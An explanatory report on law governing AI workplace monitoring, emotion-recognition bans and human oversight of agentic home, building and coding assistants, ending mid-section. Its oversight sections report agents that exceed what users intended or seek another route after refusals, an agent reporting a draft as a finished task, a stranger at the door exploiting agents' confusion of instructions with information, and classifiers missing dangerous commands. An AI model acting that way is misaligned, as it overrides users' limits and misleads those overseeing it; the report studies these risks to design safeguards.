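An office employee usually has more legal protection than a live-in nanny, but both depend on an employer for pay. So when the manager in the office meeting asks whether anyone minds the recorder, an employee's "no" is weak evidence of agreement. EU law largely accepts this and limits monitoring at work mostly by means other than consent.

### Why an employee's yes rarely counts

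According to the GDPR's preamble, consent should not be a valid ground for processing personal data where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applies this to employment because it considers workers unlikely to feel able to refuse. It concludes that employers should mostly not rely on workers' consent.

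The board allows exceptions and gives the example of a film crew that wants to shoot in one part of an office. Employees can consent freely in that case if those who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere and suffer no penalty. A similar arrangement for the office meeting would be to have someone take written notes whenever a participant objects, with no consequences for the objector.

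This doctrine doesn't give the employee a veto. An employer who can't rely on consent can use another legal ground, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's, and that ground doesn't require anyone's agreement. The employee may object afterwards, but that again means contradicting the manager. So the protection has to come from somewhere else:

- A prohibition rules out a practice even if the worker agrees to it.
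- A notice duty makes the employer tell workers what it monitors.
- A proportionality test makes the employer show that the monitoring serves a real purpose and that a milder method wouldn't do.
- A collective agreement lets workers' representatives negotiate the terms, so no individual has to refuse alone.

A 2017 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights shows how proportionality works. A Romanian company had read messages that Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer, exchanged with his fiancée and brother on a work account, and then dismissed him for breaking its ban on private use. The court ruled in his favour because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew beforehand how far the monitoring would go, whether the company had a good reason to read the messages themselves, and whether it could have done something less intrusive. He won ten years after losing his job, which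 is too slow for a worker who needs a decision about a meeting.

### What employers can monitor

A meeting recorder's transcripts can show who spoke and for how long. Activity loggers record keystrokes, open programs or screenshots. Phones, badges and vehicles reveal a worker's location. Emotion inference estimates a person's mood from their voice, face, words or body. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes software that uses webcam images of movements and facial expressions to judge whether employees are paying attention. It adds that employers can also track body temperature, sweat and the frequency of bathroom visits.

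Online platform workers, who do tasks remotely through an app or website, face the most intensive monitoring. In a survey described in *Algorithmic control*, by the EU working-conditions agency Eurofound, three-quarters of the participating platform workers reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens.

Monitoring of conversations seems much more common in the United States than in Europe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan and four European countries. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 55 per cent of American firms monitored conversations, compared with 6 per cent in Europe. European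 law may explain some of this gap, but the survey can't establish how much.

EPRS warns that even digital tools not designed for management can come to function as algorithmic management. A manager may buy a meeting recorder to save typing, for example, but after six months its transcripts could help someone work out who misses deadlines, who complains about the workload and who has been asking colleagues about the union.

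### The effects on work and health

Employers mostly justify monitoring by saying it improves performance, but two large reviews from 2022 found no sign that it does on average. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. They found no evidence of better performance but did find more stress, whatever the characteristics of the monitoring. Workers had more positive attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

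Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples and expected to find that monitoring improved performance. The correlation was −0.01, practically zero. Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as wasting the employer's resources. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that two things have in common, so monitoring accounts for only about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between the people studied.

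Those small averages may understate the harm, because some of the experiments bore little resemblance to a job. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects in real workplaces. The field studies are also limited because so many took place in call centres, where work was already highly standardised. Both reviews predate the AI recorders now on sale, so they are better evidence about counting calls and keystrokes than about summarising conversations.

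More recent surveys cover a wider range of jobs. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, in which 19 per cent of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance. Monitored employees were more likely to report "job strain", which means that a job's demands exceed the resources a worker has to meet them, such as autonomy and support. Employees with both strain and monitoring reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict, and less engagement than the two factors separately would predict.

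The extra effect was small, and it didn't appear for every kind of algorithmic management. Automated task allocation made no difference to how strain affected people, and automated scheduling seemed to soften the effects a little. The survey asked people about their jobs only once, so it can't show that monitoring caused the exhaustion. Companies may monitor demanding jobs more closely.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), researchers at the European Commission, found a similar pattern in a separate survey of all 27 EU countries. Algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. The associations were strongest where software directed how people carried out their tasks and how fast they worked, and workers exposed to several practices tended to fare worse. This survey also can't establish cause and effect, but it suggests that the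 software's purpose matters more than whether an employer uses any.

Some studies do find benefits from monitoring. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies involving call centres, found that call quality was higher when employees were assessed more often. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a specific target, and other research in which monitoring improved well-being, performance and satisfaction, particularly when employers used it to support and develop workers. But in their own analysis, performance targets and feedback seemed to worsen the effects of monitoring on well-being, so a target that saves fuel may also put pressure on pilots.

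Monitoring for safety has a different purpose and needs different data. A location sensor can find a worker after an accident without reporting anything on an ordinary day. The National Law Review mentions sensors that detect distracted or tired drivers. A driver may well accept such a sensor if it only sounds an alarm in the cab, but reject it if it sends the manager a weekly score. The safety argument is much harder to make for monitoring office meetings, where injuries are unlikely.

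### Prohibitions on emotion inference

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even if workers consent, so a manager can't get around it by asking an employee to sign a form.

The act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the workplace ban. A recorder that detects anger in an employee's tone therefore breaks the rule. One that transcribes the employee's words and has a language model label them "frustrated" probably doesn't, although the manager learns much the same thing.

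California's AB 1883 closes that gap by forbidding employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). It covers any tool that collects employees' communications or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation, including audio surveillance. It doesn't require the inference to come from a voice or a face, so a mood report based on a transcript should count. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Hunton.

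AB 1883 is weaker in other ways. An earlier version also covered inferences from the way people walk and inferences about protected activities, which could include organising a union. It allowed safety tools only if their AI didn't make such inferences. The enacted law is looser and does not prohibit a surveillance tool used "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that software that listens for anger helps to prevent violence, and a court might have to decide whether the exception applies.

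The penalty is at most $500 per violation, a negligible amount for a large employer unless an authority counts each meeting or employee as a separate violation. Reports differ on whether employees can sue. In early September, California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) said the bill created a private right of action. The National Law Review says the enacted law has none, though workers may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under another California statute. The text of AB 1883 gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, which supports the National Law Review's account.

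### A ban that stops at the bathroom door

A legislature can also prohibit monitoring in certain places, as California did with AB 1331, which the governor signed on the same day as AB 1883. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) says that employers may no longer monitor locker rooms, break rooms, or off-duty workers, but the enacted text on the same page prohibits monitoring only in bathrooms.

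Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) reproduces, covered a range of employee-only areas and let workers leave tracking devices behind when off duty. Legislators removed those parts before the bill passed, but some summaries evidently weren't updated, which explains the confusion.

The final law lets employees leave surveillance tools behind when they go to the bathroom, unless they are legally required to stay available during breaks. Employers may still log when someone enters and leaves, and may require a badge or personal alarm in the bathroom for identification, safety or access, provided the device records no sound or video and contains no AI. A Bee wristband would not meet these conditions. AB 1331 does not protect colleagues who discuss their pay in the break room, even though people are more likely to talk about organising there than in the bathroom.

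### Notice from the employer

The GDPR already requires employers to tell workers what personal data they collect and why. The AI Act adds duties for deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the organisations that use them under their own authority. At work, these systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance or behaviour, allocate tasks according to personal traits or behaviour, or make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Before using such a system, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

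Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, but left the ban on emotion recognition in force. For now, an employer in the EU that introduces AI to score its staff does not have to give the notice that the AI Act will require, though data protection and national labour law still apply.

Even in 2028, the duty may not cover meeting recorders, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and suppliers sell these products for taking notes. An employer who uses the transcripts to rate people has changed that purpose and may take on the heavier duties of a supplier. But someone has to discover this use first, and the employee has little chance of noticing that a remark from March influenced an appraisal in November.

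As in the Jordanian homes, a notice can also make surveillance look legitimate without making anyone freer to object.

### Works councils and collective agreements

In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer bought it for something else. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The rule suits meeting recorders much better than the AI Act's test of intended purpose, because a searchable transcript can be used to monitor people even if it was made for another purpose.

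A 2021 reform strengthened works councils' position on AI. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, cites their right to bring in outside technical experts as a good example for other countries. It argues that an employer's own risk assessment isn't enough when the employer has so much more power than workers, and that worker representatives need help to examine data sources and performance metrics. For example, a council would struggle to negotiate over a recorder if it couldn't tell whether the device analyses tone of voice.

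Deutsche Telekom is the best-known case. Negotiations there produced three instruments: a manifesto on AI, a digital roadmap and a new, more flexible form of company agreement on IT (Haipeter, 2024). Management must consult the works council before it buys new technology and must set out its digital plans for the next two years. This addresses much of Collingridge's dilemma, because the council can influence a purchase while the company can still choose another product. However, Telekom is a very large company with a strong works council, and most small German firms have no council.

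Comparisons between countries offer some evidence that collective institutions protect workers. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found that digital management was linked to poorer job quality almost entirely in central and eastern EU countries, while results in western countries were generally neutral. They argue that labour market institutions are the main reason for the difference. This is plausible, and TUAC cites evidence from Nordic countries that workers suffer less when they have substantial influence over company decisions. But eastern and western Europe also differ in wages, industries and the kinds of work people do, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of bargaining.

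In the OECD survey, 63 per cent of firms said that they already consult, but TUAC notes that they mainly consulted managers. In the office meeting, a firm that did the same would be consulting the person who wants to switch the recorder on.

### New EU rules for platforms, and perhaps for everyone

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. They can get information about the automated systems that affect their working conditions and ask a person to review important decisions, and their representatives have the right to be informed and consulted. The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. Capital's *Curierii și șoferii care lucrează prin aplicații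 sunt vizați de noi reguli* (2026) reports that the Commission urged them to do so quickly and in full.

None of this helps the employee in the office meeting, who works for an ordinary company. A courier in the EU may soon have clearer protection than an accountant against software that listens to private conversations. The Commission wants to address this gap with a Quality Jobs Act, which would cover conventional employment.

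The Commission had not proposed the act by the end of November 2026. Its second consultation of employers and unions ended on September 28. The Brussels Times reported that the ideas included transparency in automated decision-making and limits on excessive monitoring, alongside matters such as subcontracting and labour inspections. On November 30, Social Europe wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible vice-president of the Commission, hoped the Commission would adopt a proposal in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to negotiate it. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the reforms.

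### An experiment in three German firms

Advocates of consultation often cite an OECD experiment as evidence that consultation can help both workers and employers. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The workers used a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and the researchers varied its design in ways meant to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design they wanted.

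They agreed on one. Those involved judged that it would preserve the firm's productivity gains while improving workers' jobs. This result counters the assumption that every improvement for workers must reduce the employer's output. A company that never asks its workers may miss a slightly different version of the software that is nearly as productive and much less unpleasant for them.

The experiment can't support the general claim that consultation raises productivity or job quality. The people who judged the agreed design to be better had negotiated it themselves and may have wanted it to succeed, and nobody ran it in a factory for a year. All three firms were German manufacturers whose works councils took part, and firms with hostile labour relations would probably be less willing to host such a study. Milanez calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries. The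 result is best read as showing that agreement is possible under good conditions, and it gives little idea of how often a non-union call centre in another country would reach agreement.

### Employers' objections and the unions' replies

Employers object first to the cost. Somebody has to assess the system, write the notices and attend the negotiations, and a firm with 20 employees has no legal department to do it. The OECD survey found cost to be the main reason firms don't adopt algorithmic management, so adding to it could put some of them off useful tools. Unions can reply that bad software is expensive too. Social Europe argues that workers know where the bottlenecks and hazards in their jobs are, and that they end up adapting to faulty tools when management imposes a system.

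This reply is fair for a large scheduling system but less so for a cheap note-taking program. A sensible rule would let small firms use a standard agreement, negotiated once for a whole sector, instead of making each firm negotiate its own.

A related complaint is that bargaining causes delay. AI products change every few months, and a company that negotiates each update may fall behind its competitors. Telekom's flexible agreements suggest negotiating limits on use in advance and reopening talks only for changes that exceed them. The company could then adopt a better transcription model without new talks, but would have to negotiate before adding a feature that ranks speakers. Social Europe calls for bargaining over "substantial modification" of a system for much the same reason. Some delay is also intended, because management would have no reason to listen to workers who could never hold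 up a purchase.

The safety objection is stronger. The California Farm Bureau said that AB 1883 severely restrained safety and management tools, and opponents of earlier versions worried about basic security systems and sensors that detect tired drivers. The legislature responded with the safety exception and a narrower ban. The objection is still a poor argument for unrestricted monitoring, because an employer can usually use safety alerts without also using the data to evaluate workers.

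Employers also complain about overlapping rules. Eurofound lists several laws as relevant to algorithmic management: the GDPR, the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive, and two older directives, one on consulting workers and one on health and safety. Social Europe argues that these laws still leave gaps. The AI Act doesn't cover software outside its definition of AI, the platform directive covers only platforms, and a system can comply with the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets. Both sides are right, because the rules overlap and still leave some workers unprotected. A single law for all workplaces could both reduce the number of rules employers have to reconcile and protect more workers, provided that it replaced some existing duties instead of adding to them.

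Employers are also divided over the technology. Social Europe notes that 49 per cent of employers in the Flash Eurobarometer did not trust AI or algorithmic systems for decisions about their workforce. In the OECD survey, managers' most common concern was that nobody was clearly accountable when a system made a wrong decision, followed by being unable to understand its logic.

### The rules in the recorded meeting

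The table shows how these rules apply to the employee and the outside client in the office meeting, assuming the company bought the recorder to take notes.

| Rule | Employee | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Consent under the GDPR | Rarely valid | Can be valid if refusing carries no penalty |
| Proportionality under the GDPR | The company must justify recording instead of written notes | The same |
| EU ban on emotion recognition | No mood analysis from voice or face | Probably no protection |
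| California's AB 1883, from January 2027 | No mood analysis from voice, face or transcript | No protection |
| California's AB 1331 | No protection in a meeting room | No protection |
| AI Act notice, from December 2027 | Only if the company uses the recorder to evaluate staff | No protection |
| German works council | Can negotiate what the recorder does and who sees the results | Indirect protection at most |
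| Platform Work Directive | No protection in an ordinary company | No protection |

The employee is best protected in a German company with an active works council. The council could agree to the recorder on condition that it stays off until everyone present has accepted it and that any participant can stop it without giving a reason. The company would also have to delete transcripts after 30 days and never use them in appraisals. The software could enforce most of those terms. If the software logged only that someone had pressed stop, not who, the employee could object without contradicting the manager in front of the client.

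Such an agreement would also help the client, who has no vote on the works council. In a company without a council, the client may be the only person in the room who can comfortably refuse. If the client asks for the recorder to be off, the employee also goes unrecorded without having to ask.

A ban on using transcripts in appraisals is hard to enforce, because a manager who has read a summary can't forget it. An agreement with workers could give transcripts only to the people who attended and stop anyone from searching across meetings. A manager could still remember an awkward remark, but would find it harder to compile six months of such remarks.

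A works council agreement on recording assumes that the company chose the recorder. If a manager wears their own Bee, a wristband that records and transcribes conversations, the works council may not know there is anything to negotiate, and the transcript goes to an account the company doesn't control. The company would have to ban private recorders from meetings or bring them under the same agreement. Enforcing either rule would depend on colleagues noticing the wristband and reporting their own manager.

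## Human oversight of systems that act without being asked

Rules about recording limit what an always-on system captures, but some systems also act on that information. After a client meeting, a Bee can draft an email promising a delivery date. Alexa+ in a kitchen can place an order. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, correct, override or stop such a system.

Understanding, correcting, overriding and stopping a system are four separate powers. Understanding a system means knowing what it is doing and why, soon enough to respond. Correcting it means changing something it will use again, such as a mistaken note that a child in the home can eat nuts. Overriding it means replacing or reversing a single decision, such as by canceling an order. Stopping it means halting the system and leaving the home safe, with the front door locked and the oven off.

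People often have one power over a system without the others. A dinner guest could unplug a smart speaker but have no way to find out why it dimmed the lights. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also distinguishes withdrawing an agent's authority to act for someone from shutting the agent down. A customer may have the power to withdraw that authority, while the vendor has the power to shut the agent down.

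### Consent to an action

Permission for a speaker to listen in the kitchen does not include permission to spend money. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, argue that proactive household agents turn consent from a one-off agreement about data into a continuing "consent to action". *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that people agree separately to what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute.

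A single agreement at set-up can't cover everything an always-on agent does, partly because nobody can list its actions in advance. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a person traditionally consents to one action, and the consent ends once that action happens. But an agent can turn one request into a series of smaller actions across several services. Asked to "sort out dinner", it might search the calendar, choose a restaurant, pay and deal with the courier.

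Consent also depends on circumstances. A couple who let the assistant unlock the door for a dog walker at noon may not want it to do so at midnight. Even after they withdraw consent, a second agent may still be acting on the old permission.

A system that knows what people like can still act without their permission. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) argues that the dangerous purchase is one that suits the buyer's tastes but was never authorised. Even explicit permission can be too broad. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents can stay within their permissions and still do more than the user intended. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, watched it try another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

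### From proposal to action

Zhou recommends separating the part of a home system that proposes actions from the part that carries them out. An AI model does the proposing. Ordinary software with fixed rules, which gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, does the checking. If someone in the kitchen complains that the room is too bright, the process could work like this:

1. The model combines the remark with a record of which lights are on, and proposes dimming the kitchen lights to 40 per cent.
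2. The fixed software checks that the lights exist and can dim.
3. It looks up how risky the action is and, if the rules require it, asks a person.
4. It issues a permission that soon expires. HearthNet, one of the systems in Zhou's review, calls this an "execution lease" and rejects any command without a valid one.
5. The lights dim, and the system records the result.

The checks are necessary because models make mistakes. In one test that Zhou describes, language models small enough to run at home handled only about 80 to 86 per cent of noisy or unfamiliar instructions correctly. In another test, 13 models often failed on invalid commands involving several devices. Fixed rules can block some errors, such as a command to a lamp that doesn't exist, but they can't block a permitted command that nobody wanted.

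Existing products rarely work this way. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforced the permissions predictably, through fixed code or by asking the user, but none fully combined this with formally defined rules and little effort for the user. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These mostly either interrupted the user often or had another AI model review actions, with little transparency or user control.

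Asking about every action would be tiresome, so Zhou would match the permission to the risk. The levels, from lowest to highest risk, are answering questions, lighting and heating, analysing camera images, door locks, and high-risk alerts. The system could act alone at the lower levels but would need stronger confirmation at the higher ones.

### A gate that learning cannot loosen

Permission levels protect people only if the assistant can't gradually lower them. If the couple approve 30 food orders in a row, software that learns from their behaviour might infer that they no longer want to be asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to keep working, and so isn't good evidence of growing trust.

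Ferreira proposes that learning should never change the conditions of consent or the limits of an agent's authority. This means putting the required approval, or consent gate, outside the part of the system that learns. The assistant could learn that the couple like Thai food on Fridays and dislike interruptions during a meal, but it could not learn to skip the approval. Only a person could change that requirement, in a separate step.

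Permissions can also loosen indirectly. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) examines updates to the standing instructions that an agent applies to all later requests. An instruction to act more independently may lead an agent to accept an offer without approval. An instruction to report more briefly may lead it to say that a task is finished when it has only prepared a draft.

*Safe Personal RSI* proposes checking each update before the agent adopts it. The check compares only the worst category of violation before and after the update, so other categories can get worse unnoticed. When the check rejects an update, the agent keeps its previous version, which may already be failing. Ferreira's proposal is purely theoretical.

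### One evening in the kitchen

Suppose the couple's speaker also controls the lights, the front door and a payment card, and that their friend is coming to dinner.

A home assistant that dims the lights when people sit down to dinner needn't ask first, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A guest may need more light to see the food, though, so overriding the assistant shouldn't require an account; an ordinary wall switch would be enough.

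Then the main course burns, and the assistant suggests ordering Thai food. *Preference Is Not Permission* gives a purchasing agent three options: buy, ask first or decline. People in the study most often chose asking first. A useful approval request would show the restaurant, the price and every item, because the assistant may, for instance, have added the couple's usual wine without knowing that the friend has stopped drinking. The fixed software should also accept approval only from an adult, since the child can say "yes" as well.

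Forty minutes later, a stranger at the door says they have the food and asks the assistant to let them in. The model may well propose opening the door, since that would help complete the delivery, but the couple had approved only the meal order. The stranger could also be exploiting a known weakness of AI agents, which have trouble separating instructions from other information they receive. The fixed software should therefore treat speech from outside as information, never as a command.

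Before an AI system unlocks the front door for a food courier, an adult inside should have to see who is there and approve it, and that approval should expire within seconds. The adult must be inside because a former partner might still control the account from elsewhere. If nobody answers, the door stays locked and the courier can leave the food on the step.

There is little evidence about how AI agents would handle such a lock. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) gave its test agent an access token that a user could revoke instantly, a practical way to stop the agent. But the researchers left critical devices out of the home to keep the risk low. According to Zhou, the home automation platform Home Assistant describes designs that keep generative AI out of critical tasks.

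After the meal, the friend collapses while the hosts are upstairs. Calling an ambulance belongs at the top of Zhou's scale, where confirmation should be strongest, but the friend is the only person in the room and can't confirm anything. Because silence is a reason to act in this case, the speaker could announce that it will call for help in 20 seconds, then call unless somebody cancels.

That rule also has drawbacks. A fall in a television drama could set off a false call, and a violent partner could cancel a real call. Zhou suggests escalating in stages, starting with a reminder and then alerting relatives, carers or emergency services, and keeping people involved in the judgement. For a collapse, the stages would have to be very short. Some prototypes already recognise falls and cries for help, but Zhou found no proof that they work over long periods in real homes.

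### Buildings that can refuse a command

In an office, one AI agent's decision can affect hundreds of people who never dealt with it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a verifier for each building, separate from the agents, that would check every command before it reached the equipment. The verifier would use a simplified physical model of the building.

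Ghoroghi works through a hypothetical summer afternoon. At 13:20:00 the electricity grid's agent asks an office building to cut demand by 120 kilowatts from 14:00 to 16:00, with an answer due within a minute. The building operator's agent offers 150 kilowatts, because a bigger cut earns more, and plans to reduce the cooling. The verifier predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. The building's rules set an absolute limit of 28°C, and the upper estimate is 28.5°C, so the verifier blocks the plan at 13:20:19 and gives its reasons. The operator's agent then proposes cooling the building in advance and cutting only 120 kilowatts. The new upper estimate is 27.9°C, and the verifier accepts the plan at 13:20:47.

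Nobody in the building approves anything during those 47 seconds, which would hardly be enough time for a person to check the physics. People exercise oversight beforehand, when they set the limit, and afterward, when they hear an appeal. Ghoroghi calls the 28°C limit a political choice because it protects occupants who tolerate heat less well than average.

The verifier can also be wrong. A faulty sensor might make it block a safe plan or allow a harmful one. Ghoroghi wants independent people to audit it and hear appeals, and wants compensation for wrongful refusals caused by its errors. The verifier's decisions also depend heavily on the margin. Ghoroghi acknowledges that real margins are often larger than one degree, and with a margin of 1.5 degrees the verifier would have had to reject the second plan as well.

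This is a research proposal, and it depends on rules that sensors can check, such as a maximum room temperature. Sensors cannot determine whether an employee deserves a warning.

### What the law asks of the person in charge

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk workplace systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

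This covers the four powers fairly well, but gives them to whoever the employer assigns as overseer, not to the employee whom the system evaluates. Article 14 is also meant for risks that remain after a supplier has met the act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance and accuracy. A supplier therefore cannot use human oversight to justify selling an inaccurate system.

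California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, regulates employment decisions rather than the product. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), allows that person to use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

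*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, said the act would be the first such law in the United States. The bill's author had wanted a broader law, but the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments, and would usually have required notice before an employer used the software, according to Proskauer's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For The Workplace* (2026).

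### An employee with a low activity score

Suppose the employee from the office meeting works in California in August 2027, and the company also runs software that logs typing and open programs. The software scores the employee's activity at 34 out of 100 and flags them for review. The manager wants to issue a formal warning.

Someone has to corroborate the software's score because it is the manager's main reason for the warning. The company isn't exempt even if it bought the software for security, since what counts is how an employer uses a tool (National Law Review, 2026).

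The reviewer opens the log and finds six afternoons with almost no typing. The calendar shows client meetings on all six, during which the employee listened while the recorder took notes. The employee's reports were also on time. The reviewer concludes that the score is misleading, so the company can't use it to justify the warning.

If the reviewer had instead found missed deadlines and complaints from colleagues, the company could have gone ahead. When announcing the decision, it would have had to give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice would have had to state that the company relied primarily on the software and that a human corroborated the output, name a contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee could have asked for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used.

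A less careful reviewer could probably satisfy the statute's wording while learning very little. The statute accepts the data behind the score as corroboration, but checking the typing log would show only that the keyboard was idle. The National Law Review advises comparing the score with at least one other source, and says a manager who just reads the score and signs off has corroborated nothing. An earlier, stricter version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis.

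A manager's own evaluation also counts as evidence, even if the manager has been looking at the score for months. In that case, the evaluation may just repeat the score rather than provide an independent opinion.

The employer has another way around the rules, because the law doesn't define "primarily". A company could say that the score was only one factor and send no notice. If the case reaches a court or the Labor Commissioner and it emerges that the company used such a system, the company must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. This protection is valuable, but an employee who received no notice may never learn about the score. The law also doesn't stop a manager from quietly giving the employee duller work. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

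### How well people oversee

Both laws assume that a person reviewing an AI system's output will notice errors. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such output, makes this doubtful. Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers "remain aware" of this tendency, but people who are aware of it can still be affected.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The researchers concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Reviewers under SB 947 may do somewhat better, since they have to corroborate the output and not just choose whether to follow it, but the experiment gives little reason to assume they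 will.

A related problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people approving so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on their computers, approved 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment. A research firm replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

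Anthropic used these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But other studies support the results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because people had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 cases because the request didn't make the consequences clear.

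All three studies concern computer work. A household assistant would ask far less often, but it would interrupt people who were cooking or putting a child to bed.

People may oversee an agent better when it asks fewer, more meaningful questions. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. The gap supports asking the couple once about the whole dinner order instead of at every step, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with. *Options, Not Clicks* tested limited permissions, such as sending email only to one company's addresses, and the agent had to ask again before exceeding them. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with the ordinary system. The couple could set limits in the same way, by allowing orders under $40 from two restaurants they know.

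Automated review can also help, but it missed about one in nine dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which such systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission when the request was ambiguous. No classifier can determine whether the couple want a particular visitor in their home if they haven't decided.

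### Green's objection

In 2022, the public policy scholar Ben Green made the broadest case against relying on human overseers, after examining 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate and give a false sense of security. Quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green added that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

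Green's objection was about governments, but it applies closely to SB 947. An employee who loses their job will receive a notice that a human corroborated the software's output. If that human spent 90 seconds on the case, the notice makes the decision look more careful than it was.

The objection is a reason to demand evidence that the review works, but not a good reason to remove the reviewer. Without the reviewer, the employee with the low score would have had a warning on file for attending meetings. Green proposed requiring government agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before using them. An employer could test its reviewers by adding invented cases with false flags and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic's research firm tested programmers. If the reviewers miss most of the false flags, the company shouldn't use the scores for discipline.

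### Oversight as a job

Poor oversight may partly result from badly designed work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people experienced in marking computer science or psychology. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers.

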